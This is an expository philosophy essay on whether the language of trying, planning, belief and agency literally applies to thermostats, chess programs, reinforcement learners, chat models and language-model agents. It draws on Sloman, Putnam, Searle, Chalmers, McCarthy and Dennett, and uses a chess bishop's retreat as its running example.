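# Trying, planning and referring in computing systems, and whether such systems are agents

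## The words and the machines they are applied to

A computer program playing White in a game of chess has a bishop on the square b5. Its opponent moves a pawn to a6, where it can take the bishop, and a second later the program moves the bishop back to a4. An engineer with the right instruments could describe that second without mentioning chess: voltages rose and fell across many transistors, memory cells changed their charge, and parts of a screen changed colour. Someone watching the game would more likely say that the program was trying to save its bishop.

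Nobody disputes the first description, but it is an open question whether the second is also true and, if so, what about the machine makes it true. The same question arises when people say that a language model plans a line of verse, or that an assistant asks a question or refers to itself. Words that describe a system by what it believes, wants, tries, plans, asks or refers to make up the intentional vocabulary, and none of them is a term of physics. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the answer matters partly because people explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires and will do the same with machines. It also matters because, on some views, a thing can be harmed only if it has desires that can be frustrated.

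Even "the bishop moved" does not directly describe physical events, since no lump of matter travelled from b5 to a4 inside the computer. The bishop belongs to a virtual machine, a running system in which software defines the parts and events (such as files, board positions and moves) and hardware carries them out. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman argues that such machines have causal powers even though the chain of physical causes underneath has no gaps. His *Supervenience and Implementation* (1998) starts from compilers and operating systems, whose workings engineers understand. So there is at least one level of description between a chess program's voltages and its trying to do something.

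### Intentionality, intention, intensionality

Three words in this subject look nearly alike but mean different things. One of them, intentionality, means aboutness. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives the examples of his belief that the weather in South Bend is dreary, which is about a city in Indiana, and the needle of his car's fuel gauge, which is about the amount of fuel in the tank. What a mental state is about need not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* shows how odd this makes the relation by contrasting it with kissing. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, then Caesar exists, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. Chess programs raise the same puzzle, because most of the positions they compute never occur on any board.

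Franz Brentano, who brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental states have it and that nothing else does. The fuel gauge seems to be a counterexample. Speaks replies on Brentano's behalf that the gauge has only derived intentionality, which comes from the minds of the people who make and read it, while minds have original intentionality.

An intention is a commitment to do something or bring something about, and it guides later thought and action. Intentions are about things, as beliefs and hopes are, so they are one case of intentionality. A fuel gauge has derived intentionality but no intentions. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention, "choice with commitment", and separates intending from wanting, since a person can intend to exercise this evening without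 wanting to at all.

Intensionality, with an *s*, is a feature of sentences. A place in a sentence is intensional if replacing an expression there with another that refers to the same thing can make a true sentence false. The standard example is Lois Lane, who does not know that Clark Kent is Superman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* discusses this example at length. "Lois believes that Superman is strong" is true, but replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" seems to make it false, even though both names refer to the same man.

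Substitution can also fail in reports of trying. Suppose the bishop on b5 is the programmer's daughter's favorite piece. If the program moved the bishop, it moved her favorite piece, but it could have been trying to save the bishop without trying to save her favorite piece. Some philosophers have proposed failure of substitution as the test for aboutness, but Speaks thinks it is a poor test. "The thick blue line on my map represents the St. Joseph River" ascribes aboutness but seems to allow substitution. Substitution can also fail without aboutness. Suppose that all and only the animals with hearts have kidneys. Mammals may run a higher risk of heart failure because they have hearts, but it would be false to say "because they have kidneys", even though nothing in that sentence is about anything in the relevant sense.

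Believing that something is so, or wanting or intending it to be so, is a propositional attitude. Each such attitude has three parts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, Ahmed (the subject) hopes (the attitude) that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life (the proposition). Someone else may fear or doubt the same proposition. Not every word in the intentional vocabulary fits this pattern. Referring to a thing, for example, is not an attitude to a proposition. Philosophers disagree about whether seeking is one. "Jack and Jill are seeking water" describes a propositional attitude if it means that they strive that they find water, but that analysis is disputed.

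*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines belief and desire in ways that have a long history in both philosophy and computer science. A belief is a representation of what things are like, and a desire is a representation of a target state, a ranking of possible states, or an assignment of numbers to them. These definitions are undemanding, and people who deny that machines have beliefs usually mean something more by "belief".

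### Two senses of "agent"

In computing, Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, define an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Its behaviour is then a function

f : P\* → A

where P\* is the set of all possible histories of input and A the set of available actions. Their toy example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If the current square is dirty, it sucks; otherwise it moves to the other square. That one rule fills in the whole table from histories to actions.

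The definition is very broad. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides adapted from the same book, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. Russell and Norvig accept that one could treat even a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when given "2 + 2 =", objecting only that this would not help anyone understand calculators. They use the word "agent" to analyse systems rather than to divide everything into agents and non-agents. They call an agent rational if it selects the action expected to do best on a performance measure, given its inputs and built-in knowledge. The designer typically devises that measure, and this definition does not require the agent to contain a representation of it.

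People working in AI often use the word "agent" more narrowly. Chai and Railton point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) that people do not typically call an image classifier an agent, because it only predicts and categorises.

*Action*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes what people do intentionally, such as making a phone call or protesting an injustice, from the way a fire acts on the log it burns and the further sense in which ants act when they build a nest. The encyclopedia's *Agency* sets out the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this conception, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. If a woman turns on the light and so alerts a burglar, only turning on the light is intentional, but alerting the burglar is also her action because she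 did it by turning on the light. The standard theory adds that the right mental states, such as a desire to see and a belief about the switch, must cause the movement in the right way.

A thermostat is therefore an agent on Roli's list but not on Davidson's account, unless it has reasons. Writers cause confusion when they switch between these senses without noticing. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium at which philosophers and AI researchers asked whether they meant the same thing by "agent". The organisers worried that talk of "AI agents" leads to talk of machines' choices and intentions. One speaker, the philosopher Jeff Sebo, proposed three grades of agency instead of a single line between agents and non-agents. Minimal agency is goal-directed and adaptive behaviour; intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions; and rational agency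 adds the capacity to revise one's beliefs and desires in the light of reasons.

### Five machines

A **thermostat** contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools and closes a switch, which starts the heating. As the room warms, the strip bends back and the heating stops. Its policy (the rule by which a system selects an action in each situation) is to turn the heating on below 19.5 degrees, turn it off above 20.5, and otherwise change nothing. People say it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees.

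**A chess program that searches.** This program generates the moves open to it, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on to some depth, and then scores the positions it has reached by a formula that people wrote. Write V(p, n) for the value of position p when n moves of lookahead remain. Then

- V(p, 0) is the score of p;
- V(p, n) is the largest V(p′, n − 1) among the positions p′ one move away if the program is to move, and the smallest if its opponent is.

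A simple program could evaluate the position from the start of this section by counting a bishop or knight as 3 points and a pawn as 1, and looking ahead two moves. The opening is the Ruy Lopez, in which Black also has a knight on c6. If White castles, the pawn takes the bishop and the value is −3. If the bishop takes the knight, a pawn takes the bishop and the value is 0. If the bishop retreats to a4, Black can capture nothing and the value is also 0. Finer terms in the score, such as how freely the pieces can move, break the tie. Real programs look much further ahead, but this is the computation the onlooker described as trying to save the bishop.

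**A game player trained by reinforcement learning.** The player begins with more or less random moves and receives a number at the end of each game, say 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A training procedure then adjusts the player's internal settings so that choices which led to higher numbers become more likely. The best-known case is Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. As Chai and Railton describe, it built up an evaluative model of the game that led it to entirely novel moves. AlphaZero looks ahead when it plays, as the previous program does, but it learned to evaluate positions through training instead of using a programmer's formula that assigns values to pieces such as bishops.

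**A chat model.** A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A surrounding program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the reply is complete. The network first learns to predict a very large body of writing, and developers then train it further to act as an assistant. In a common method, a second network, the reward model, scores candidate replies in the context of a dialogue, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) stresses that the scores track the aggregate preferences of paid raters, not what the person now typing wants, which will matter for the question of what a chat model means by its words. Users describe this machine in mental terms more freely than any of the others. They ask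 it for advice, joke with it and confide in it, and according to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) some fall in love.

A **language-model agent** is the same kind of network run in a loop and given tools. A person might ask it to find and repair a fault in some software. The model produces text that names a command, the surrounding program runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model then produces the next command. The loop runs until the output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit. Notes saved to a file can serve as memory between stretches of work. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Chai and Railton list piloting vehicles, making financial trades, regulating dangerous industrial processes and proposing diagnoses among the jobs that AI systems have begun to do. They say that much of the use of such agents is in tasks whose steps nobody could fully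 specify in advance. People still set most of the end goals, and the system's freedom lies in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans.

### Three families of answer

Answers to whether the intentional vocabulary is true of these machines fall into three groups. A person can consistently give different answers for different words, such as "searches" and "wants", or for different machines, such as the thermostat and the agent.

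On the first view, the words are literally true of at least some machines. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys the main philosophical theories of belief and desire and concludes that, on a wide range of them, language-model agents can have both. Theories that require a human-like inner organisation may exclude such systems. People who hold the first view can disagree about what makes an ascription true. Many realists require the right internal states with the right contents, while interpretationists require only that ascribing beliefs and desires explains and predicts the system's behaviour well, which is the idea behind Daniel Dennett's intentional stance.

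A second group of views holds that the words are false if taken literally, even if they are useful. *Can AI systems have free will?* attributes this position to a critic who regards talk of machine agents as a useful heuristic about mechanistic devices. At the 2026 symposium, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi said that current language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in linguistic data. She considered the habit of treating them as agents dangerous. The computer scientist Audrey Durand was less concerned about the language itself. Researchers have long spoken of "training" a model without implying that it learns as people do. As Facal reports her view, the harm comes when people assume from similar behaviour that humans and machines also work in similar ways.

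On the third family of views, the words are true in a reduced sense. Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree. They profile each system on seven capacities, including representation, planning and learning, and see little reason to deny that a robotic vacuum cleaner is an agent to some degree, as long as everyone remembers that it ranks low on these capacities. David Chalmers instead coins weaker terms, "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire". A system has a quasi-belief if observers can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not it really has the belief.

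## Descriptions of programs that physics cannot express

If the squares, pieces and legal moves in a chess program are only a convenient way of talking about electronics, the case for machine goals looks poor from the start, since a program can hardly be trying to save a bishop that is not really under attack. Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, argues that they are real. His argument has four premises:

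1. "Checkmate" has no definition in the terms of physics.
2. The laws of chess do not follow from the laws of physics.
3. A running chess program nevertheless depends on physical machinery, and the machinery, when it works, ensures that the program's states and events exist.
4. Those events have causes and effects, including physical effects.

If all four hold, some of what goes on inside a computer is real and makes things happen, although nobody could describe it in the vocabulary of physics. Sloman calls such states "non-physical" only in this sense. He does not think the computer contains anything besides matter.

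A king is in checkmate if an enemy piece attacks it and no legal move ends the attack. That situation can exist in carved wood, in ink on the postcards of two players, or in a phone's memory, and it is hard to see what physical property all of these share and everything else lacks. Defining checkmate by listing every physical arrangement that counts as one would take an endless list, because people may someday build computers out of materials that nobody has thought of yet. Whoever wrote the list would also have to understand chess already to know what belongs on it.

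Sloman supports the second premise by observing that the rules of chess could change while physics stayed the same. This happened in the late fifteenth century. Before then, the queen moved only one square at a time, so a position in which a queen now gives checkmate from across the board was not checkmate in 1400.

### One move at four levels

Suppose a simple machine stores the board as 64 numbers, one for each square. The squares are numbered along the rows, starting with a1 as 0, so a4 is 24 and b5 is 33. The machine stores 0 for an empty square and 3 for a white bishop, and an electric charge in a memory cell represents the binary digit 1. The bishop's retreat from b5 to a4 then has four descriptions.

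| Level | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Chess | White's bishop retreats from b5, where a pawn could take it, to a4 |
| Data structures | Entry 33 of the board changes from 3 to 0, and entry 24 changes from 0 to 3 |
| Machine instructions | The processor writes 0 to one memory address and 3 to another |
| Voltages | Two memory cells lose their charge and two others gain one |

Nobody could work out what a program is doing from its operations on bits alone. Writing 0 to an address might clear a square in a chess program or delete a character in a word processor. More generally, Sloman points out that the same sequence of operations on bits can carry out quite different processes in different virtual machines. A bishop in the chess program also has no fixed place in the hardware, since the operating system may move the board to other parts of memory between turns. Virtual machines can even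 have structures that are impossible for physical objects. For example, two lists in a computer can each contain the other, which two boxes cannot do.

Engineers call the relation between the levels implementation. The charges implement the numbers, and the numbers implement the position. Sloman thinks this is closely related to what philosophers call supervenience, where nothing can differ at the higher level unless something differs at the lower one. The lower level can still differ when the higher level is the same, as when two computers with very different circuits hold the same position. This is called multiple realisation.

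Things outside the computer sometimes help implement a program's states. Sloman points out that a state of a person or a computer can refer to London or the Eiffel Tower, and that what it refers to depends partly on its causal and spatial links with that thing. For example, a chess robot might play on a wooden board and keep a record of the position. If a child takes the bishop from b5 while the robot's camera is off, the record that there is a bishop on b5 becomes false, although nothing in the robot has changed. A program that plays only on a board in its own memory is a simpler case, because the things its records describe are also inside it.

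### Whether physics leaves the software anything to do

The fourth premise is the most controversial. When the pawn arrives on a6, the threat to the bishop seems to cause a change on the screen. But that change is a physical event, and the circuits alone seem enough to produce it. The causal exclusion argument turns this into an objection:

- The threat to the bishop is not identical with any physical event.
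- Every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause.
- No event has more than one sufficient cause, leaving aside coincidences such as two bullets that hit a victim at the same moment.

It follows that the threat does not cause the change on the screen, because the circuits already cause it. Philosophers devised this argument about human minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls it the leading objection to nonreductive physicalism, the view that behaviour has both sufficient physical causes and distinct mental causes. So anyone who uses the argument to deny that a threat can cause a program to move its bishop has to explain why it does not equally prove that thirst never causes a person to go to the kitchen.

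Sloman replies that the argument treats causation as a kind of fluid that obeys a conservation law, so that any used up in physical processes is unavailable to chess. He suggests analysing causal claims as conditionals about what happens, or would happen, if something else did. "If the transistors are in these states, the screen will change" and "if a pawn attacks the bishop, the screen will change" can both be true, because an event can have alternative sets of sufficient conditions. This reply rejects the rule that an event has only one sufficient cause, but it does not challenge the completeness of physics. Sloman compares the chess case to poverty, which can cause theft though physics describes neither.

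It does not settle which conditionals matter, though. If a barometer falls, a storm will probably follow, but barometers do not cause storms. List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, use a more definite account, on which a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. In its simplest form, F makes a difference to G if two conditionals are true:

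- if F were present, G would be present;
- if F were absent, G would be absent.

Suppose the program retreats its bishop when a Black pawn attacks it, but would have castled if Black had moved a pawn to h6 instead. The threat then passes both tests for causing the retreat, because the bishop retreats with the threat and stays without it. The exact physical state of the computer at that moment, down to the last electron, passes only the first test, so it did not make the difference to whether the bishop retreated. If one memory cell had held a few electrons fewer, that exact state would have been absent, but the cell would still have counted as charged, the pawn would still have attacked, and the bishop would still have retreated.

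List and Menzies conclude that whether a higher-level property loses its causal role to a lower-level one is contingent, and that one important version of the exclusion principle supports the causal autonomy of some higher-level properties. The chess program can also illustrate a case in which the higher-level property loses its role. Retreating the bishop and taking the knight were equal by the simple count of material. If a stray charge in one memory cell had settled the tie, that charge would have made the difference between retreating and capturing. The threat would not have, since it was present in either case.

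A critic might look for a coarser physical property than P, such as being in any of the vast number of states in which a pawn attacks the bishop. This property passes both tests as well as T does. But only someone who knows chess could specify which states it covers, so it seems to be the threat under another name. A more serious objection is that one need not accept this account of causation. Some philosophers think that a cause must produce its effect, as a push moves a door, and they can say that the electrons alone produce the retreat, whether or not the electrons pass the second test. If the difference-making reply is right and P does not cause the retreat, defenders of physics as a complete account of causes must also restate their principle in terms of sufficient conditions instead of difference-makers.

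### Whether every wall runs every program

These descriptions assume that there is a fact about which program a machine is running. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly said that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. If so, the wall is also playing chess, and calling the computer a chess player gives no information about the computer.

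Suppose a machine has two states, A and B, and always goes from A to B and from B to A. Suppose also that a wall's complete physical states during four successive minutes are s1, s2, s3 and s4. Putnam argued that such states never repeat, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the object. We can define a new state *a* as "s1 or s3" and another, *b*, as "s2 or s4", and let *a* stand for A and *b* for B.

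| | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete state of the wall | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
| Defined state | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| State of the machine | A | B | A | B |

The wall has gone through A, B, A, B, as the rules require. The same method works for longer programs. Someone could list the states the chess program passed through before moving the bishop and pair them one by one with states of the wall.

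Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answers that a match of this kind is not enough for implementation. "From A go to B" is a rule about what the machine would do whenever it was in A, and a record of what it did once cannot establish that. A real two-state circuit follows the rule whether or not the sun is shining, but the wall does not. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the wall would have started in s1, which counts as A, and then passed into a cooler state that the mapping does not cover.

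The mapping also leaves out whatever the machine did not do. Suppose the machine had two more states, with the rules "from C go to D" and "from D go to C", and never entered C during those four minutes. Chalmers requires an implementation to have a physical state that counts as C and would lead to one that counts as D, but Putnam's construction supplies neither. The chess-playing wall fails in the same way. The computer would have replied if Black had moved a pawn to h6, but the wall has only the states of the game that was played. The wall therefore matches only a trace of the program, which is the series of states on one run.

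Two forum posts show how much the mapping itself contributes. *Caio Petroncini's Shortform* notes that the rule for reading bits off a chip's voltages is fixed before any program runs and stays the same whatever the chip computes. By contrast, someone must already know the computation to construct the wall's mapping. According to *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, a list of consecutive whole numbers would serve as well as the rock, because the mapping merely lists the computation's steps.

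Chalmers shows that his own counterfactual test is easier to pass than it looks. Suppose the wall has a clock, meaning any part that runs through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning a part that stays at whatever setting it has. Successive states of the clock can stand for A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and for C, D, C, D when it is at 2. The wall passes the test because, if the dial had been at 2 instead of 1, it would have gone reliably from C to D. An object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. They are also too simple to describe a chess program, which has to respond to its opponent.

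Adding input does not entirely remove the problem. Suppose a simple program outputs 0 whatever number it receives, while a complicated one does a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. A machine running the simple program also implements the complicated one if it has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but says "it seems that we are stuck with it" as long as each state of an automaton has no internal structure.

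Chalmers therefore proposes combinatorial-state automata, whose states have many components, each with its own rule for changing. An object implements such an automaton only if separate parts of the object correspond to the separate components and affect one another in the right way. For the chess program, a change in the part that stands for a6 would have to alter what happens in the part that stands for b5. Very few objects have this much of the right structure. Chalmers stipulates that the parts be distinct physical regions, though he allows that there are alternatives. He may need an alternative for ordinary computers because, as Sloman says, memory management keeps changing which piece of hardware holds which piece of data.

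Even by a strict test, a machine may be running more than one program. Take a circuit whose output voltage is high when both input voltages are high and low otherwise. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the circuit computes "and". If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same circuit computes "or", because the output is then 1 when at least one input is 1. Both descriptions hold for every possible input. Shagrir argues that systems that implement several automata at once undermine the thesis that running the right program is enough for having a mind, since such a system might have several minds.

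Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to what a system would have done in other circumstances. He defends only the claim that, over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of a program running on a particular input, and he concludes that no functional account can explain feelings or visual experiences. Chalmers mentions a related worry from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Cutting a connection in an idle part of a system changes what the system would do in other circumstances, but it is hard to believe that it changes what the system is experiencing now. This may be a good argument about experience, but it is a much weaker objection to calling something a chess program, since what the program would do against other moves is a large part of what anyone means by "chess program".

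### Whether people put the program there

Searle accepts that a tighter definition of computation could probably stop the wall from running Wordstar. He thinks that a deeper problem would remain, because 0s and 1s are not physical features in the way that mass is. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody proposes to make one out of pigeons. But pigeons that peck in the right order could make up a computer, provided that someone treats the pecks as symbols. In his view computation therefore exists only relative to an observer, and a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware. (His better-known Chinese room argument is a different one: it grants that the machine has symbols and denies that they are enough for meaning.)

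Searle sees that his view fits badly with how people talk about computers. They say that a key had a certain effect because the machine was running the text editor vi and not emacs, which looks like an ordinary causal explanation. Searle answers that such explanations either work by referring to the programmer's intentions or tell us only that some cause lies behind a pattern. This answer is not very convincing, because a bug in vi has effects that its programmer never intended. Also, the same key would have done something else if the machine had been running emacs, so the choice of program passes the difference-making test for causation.

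Searle has a point about where the 0s and 1s come from. Preston argues in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence* that the machine's designers had to assign 1 to one kind of voltage and 0 to another, and could equally well have done the reverse. Once they have done so, however, whether the machine is a computer is an objective matter and does not depend on what an onlooker thinks. Preston compares this to currency. Whether a piece of paper is money depends on what a central bank did in the past and is not up to the person holding it. He concludes that computers literally compute, though computing is not an intrinsic property of them.

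Other critics question the contrast between physical and observer-relative properties. White, in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, gives the example of a melting ice cube. Physicists explain the melting by an increase in entropy, which they define by choosing certain large-scale quantities to describe the system, but the ice melts whether or not anyone is there to choose them. He also gives the example of DNA. Nothing about a triple of bases itself makes it stand for a particular amino acid, yet cells process DNA without an interpreter. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, objects to using a momentary slice of a wall as the test case, and argues that the test case should be a system whose parts have dispositions to interact over time. He adds that most defenders of computational psychology regard the higher levels as fully real, although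 Dennett thinks that computational patterns are partly indeterminate because they depend on the intentional stance.

The bishop example suggests separating what a program's states mean from whether they have effects. The designers could have used low voltage for 1, or 7 instead of 3 for a white bishop, and the program would still have retreated under attack and castled otherwise. People chose the code, but their choice does not make those conditionals true. Searle could still say that the pattern is a game of chess, rather than a model of a battle with the same structure, only because of how people use the machine. That seems right about what the states mean, but whether they have effects does not depend on their meaning.

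### Poverty, checkmate and belief

On Sloman's argument, the states of a running program are like poverty, economic inflation and the inheritance of property in having causes and effects that cannot be described in the terms of physics. None of those three is a believer or an agent. For example, a country with 10% annual inflation is not trying to make its savers poorer. Sloman's examples of non-physical functions include making a plan, taking a decision and multiplying two numbers, so being non-physical in his sense does not distinguish planning from arithmetic.

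He looks for the difference in a system's architecture, meaning its parts and how they interact. It makes no sense to ask how well a computer defragments its files if it has no file manager, and he thinks that many mental words likewise don't apply to systems that lack the parts those words presuppose. Reactive mechanisms respond automatically to the conditions that trigger them. Deliberative mechanisms consider possible futures and form plans, and some systems have a further layer that monitors and redirects the others. A thermostat has only reactive mechanisms. A chess program that searches considers possible futures, but only possible positions on the board, and whether that is enough for trying or planning depends on what those words require.

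## Predicting a machine by ascribing beliefs and goals

Sloman decides whether a mental word fits a machine by looking at the machine's parts. Other writers start with what people gain by describing a machine as having beliefs and goals. If that description lets people predict or repair the machine better than any other description does, that may be reason enough to accept it.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy calls ascribing beliefs and goals to a machine legitimate if the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Separately, he calls the ascription useful if it helps someone understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

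McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat much like the one with the bending strip. He ascribes three beliefs to it ("The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK") and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, its own beliefs or even whether the heating is on. He also sees no need to say that it understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is part of our language, not part of the thermostat.

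He considers this ascription legitimate but barely useful, because anyone can understand a thermostat without it. Its one small benefit is that the same description, "it believes the room is too cold", fits thermostats that measure temperature in different ways, such as with a metal strip or an electronic sensor.

Ascribing beliefs and goals is more useful for larger systems. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. In another of his examples, an operating system that shares one computer among many users won't run someone's program, perhaps because it believes that he has used up his quota or that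 he doesn't want to run anything. An engineer can often test these guesses without knowing much about how the system works. Even an engineer who has the complete program may need them, since the machine's current state is hard to observe and a simulation could be a billion times too slow.

McCarthy proposed criteria for judging a whole assignment of beliefs to a machine's states, because he did not think anyone could define belief in general by listing the states that count as believing something. In a good assignment, the beliefs are mostly consistent, they change sensibly as information comes in, and the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. A good assignment also includes no unnecessary beliefs. A stone that never changes or acts gets none, because it can be explained equally well without them.

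It is less clear that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat passes McCarthy's own test for legitimacy. Someone who hears that a guest believes the room is too cold can infer that the guest may ask for a blanket or close a window, but nothing similar follows from saying that a thermostat believes it. McCarthy prefers to ascribe each mental quality separately, and he declines to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X". That policy is workable for an engineer, but it leaves open how many of the usual features of belief a state can lack and still count as a belief.

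### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three strategies, or stances, that someone could use to predict a chess computer's next move. Here they are for the program whose bishop on b5 a pawn has just attacked:

- From the **physical stance**, one applies the laws of nature to the computer's actual physical state and traces the electrical events until a move appears on the screen.
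- From the **design stance**, one assumes that the parts work as designed and follows the program's instructions, calculating the value of each move as the program would.
- From the **intentional stance**, one assumes that the program has certain information and certain goals, such as winning and keeping its pieces, and asks what the most rational move would be.

The intentional stance is by far the quickest here. A beginner can see that castling would lose the bishop, and will expect the program to retreat or capture something. But it is also the riskiest. A prediction from the design stance fails if the machine breaks down, and a breakdown can be predicted only from the physical stance. A prediction from the intentional stance fails then too, but it can also fail when the program works as written, if its designers wrote it badly.

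Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent who hoped to win had to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human player, and Dennett noted that anyone who refused would have to "accept its checkmates".

Dennett's definition of an intentional system requires only that people can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He did not conclude that the chess-playing computer really has beliefs. People could call what they ascribe "belief-analogues" or "information complexes" and make the same predictions. But he warned that talk of information is as problematic as talk of belief. A man who owns an encyclopedia in a language he can't read has its information in some sense, but not in the sense that would explain a chess move.

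On this early account, choosing a stance is a practical decision. An opponent can treat a machine as an intentional system, the engineer improving it can treat it as a design, and whoever repairs it can treat it as a physical object, without contradicting one another. McCarthy agreed with most of this but thought that Dennett credited the chess programs with too much. He objected that their beliefs almost always concerned particular positions, and that no program of the time could represent a general fact such as that Black has a weak pawn White might exploit.

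### When a pattern is real

Predictions keep succeeding only if there is some order in the world they can draw on, so beliefs may be more than convenient fictions even if choosing a stance is a practical matter. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that physicists have good reason to take seriously. His general test is that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every bit, whether or not anyone can come up with that description.

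His example is a set of six frames, each with 10 rows of 90 dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on along each row, which gives five black squares with white gaps between them. It also added varying amounts of random noise to the frames. The squares are obvious in the frame with the least noise and invisible in the frame with the most.

To send someone a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If the receiver already knows the bar pattern, the sender can instead transmit only the exceptions. The simplest way is to give the number of each dot that differs from the pattern, which takes 10 bits per exception because 2¹⁰ is the first power of 2 above 900. A cleverer code takes advantage of how rare exceptions are. If a fraction p of the dots have been flipped at random, information theory puts the average cost of the best code at about 900 × H(p) bits,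 where H is the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Dots flipped | Exceptions | Bits to number each exception | Bits with the best code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

At 1% noise, using the pattern shortens the message by more than nine-tenths. At 25%, the level in two of Dennett's frames, numbering the exceptions takes many more bits than sending every dot, but the best code still saves 170 bits. So the pattern is real by Dennett's test, although someone who tried only numbering the exceptions would miss it. The sender must also describe the bar pattern once, but this matters less as more frames follow. At 50%, the best code saves nothing, and Dennett declines to say that the frame contains a hidden pattern, even though the same program printed it.

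People often want less than a perfect copy. They may care only that the frame shows bars with 25% noise, or only that it shows bars. The same is usually true when they predict people and machines. Someone who expects a chess computer to retreat its bishop doesn't care which memory cells change.

### A chess player made of cells

Dennett gets from dots to beliefs through the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It is played on a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every tick, each cell changes according to how many of its eight neighbours are on:

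- if exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick;
- if exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is;
- otherwise the cell is off.

That is the entire physics of the Life world, so anyone who knows which cells are on can predict every later tick with certainty. But people who watch Life on a screen soon start to talk about larger things, such as the glider, an arrangement of five cells that returns to its original shape after four ticks, one square further along the diagonal. The glider has moved, even though cells can't. Observers can make rougher predictions at this level, such as that an "eater" will destroy a glider that runs into it if no stray debris gets in the way.

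One could in principle build a universal computer from gliders and similar parts. A self-reproducing version would need about 10¹³ cells, and the screen would be about three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. Such a computer could run any chess program. Suppose it is playing chess against itself. An observer who works from Conway's rule would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks to find its next move. Someone who knows which streams of gliders stand for which moves can instead ask what a good player would do and predict, for example, that the symbol for "rook takes queen" will appear next.

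The chess description leaves out almost everything that happens on the screen, and it will sometimes be wrong. It saves the observer calculation, whereas the bar pattern shortens the description. Mentioning chess doesn't shorten an exact record of the history, because Conway's rule and the starting cells already determine all of it. Dennett's definition in terms of length therefore doesn't quite fit his most impressive example, but it could naturally be extended to also count a pattern as real if it lets people predict what interests them with far less calculation. Some proposed measures of goal-directedness similarly start from how much assuming a goal improves prediction.

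McCarthy had already used Conway's Game of Life to argue that ascribing beliefs is more than an aid for slow thinkers. He imagined robots that are built out of Life cells and know the game's rule and their world's initial state. They could simulate their world's history, but the simulation would always run behind the world itself. No general shortcut could let them catch up, because a robot that could predict its own future could then do something else. McCarthy claims without proof that a successful robot in this world would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the other robots.

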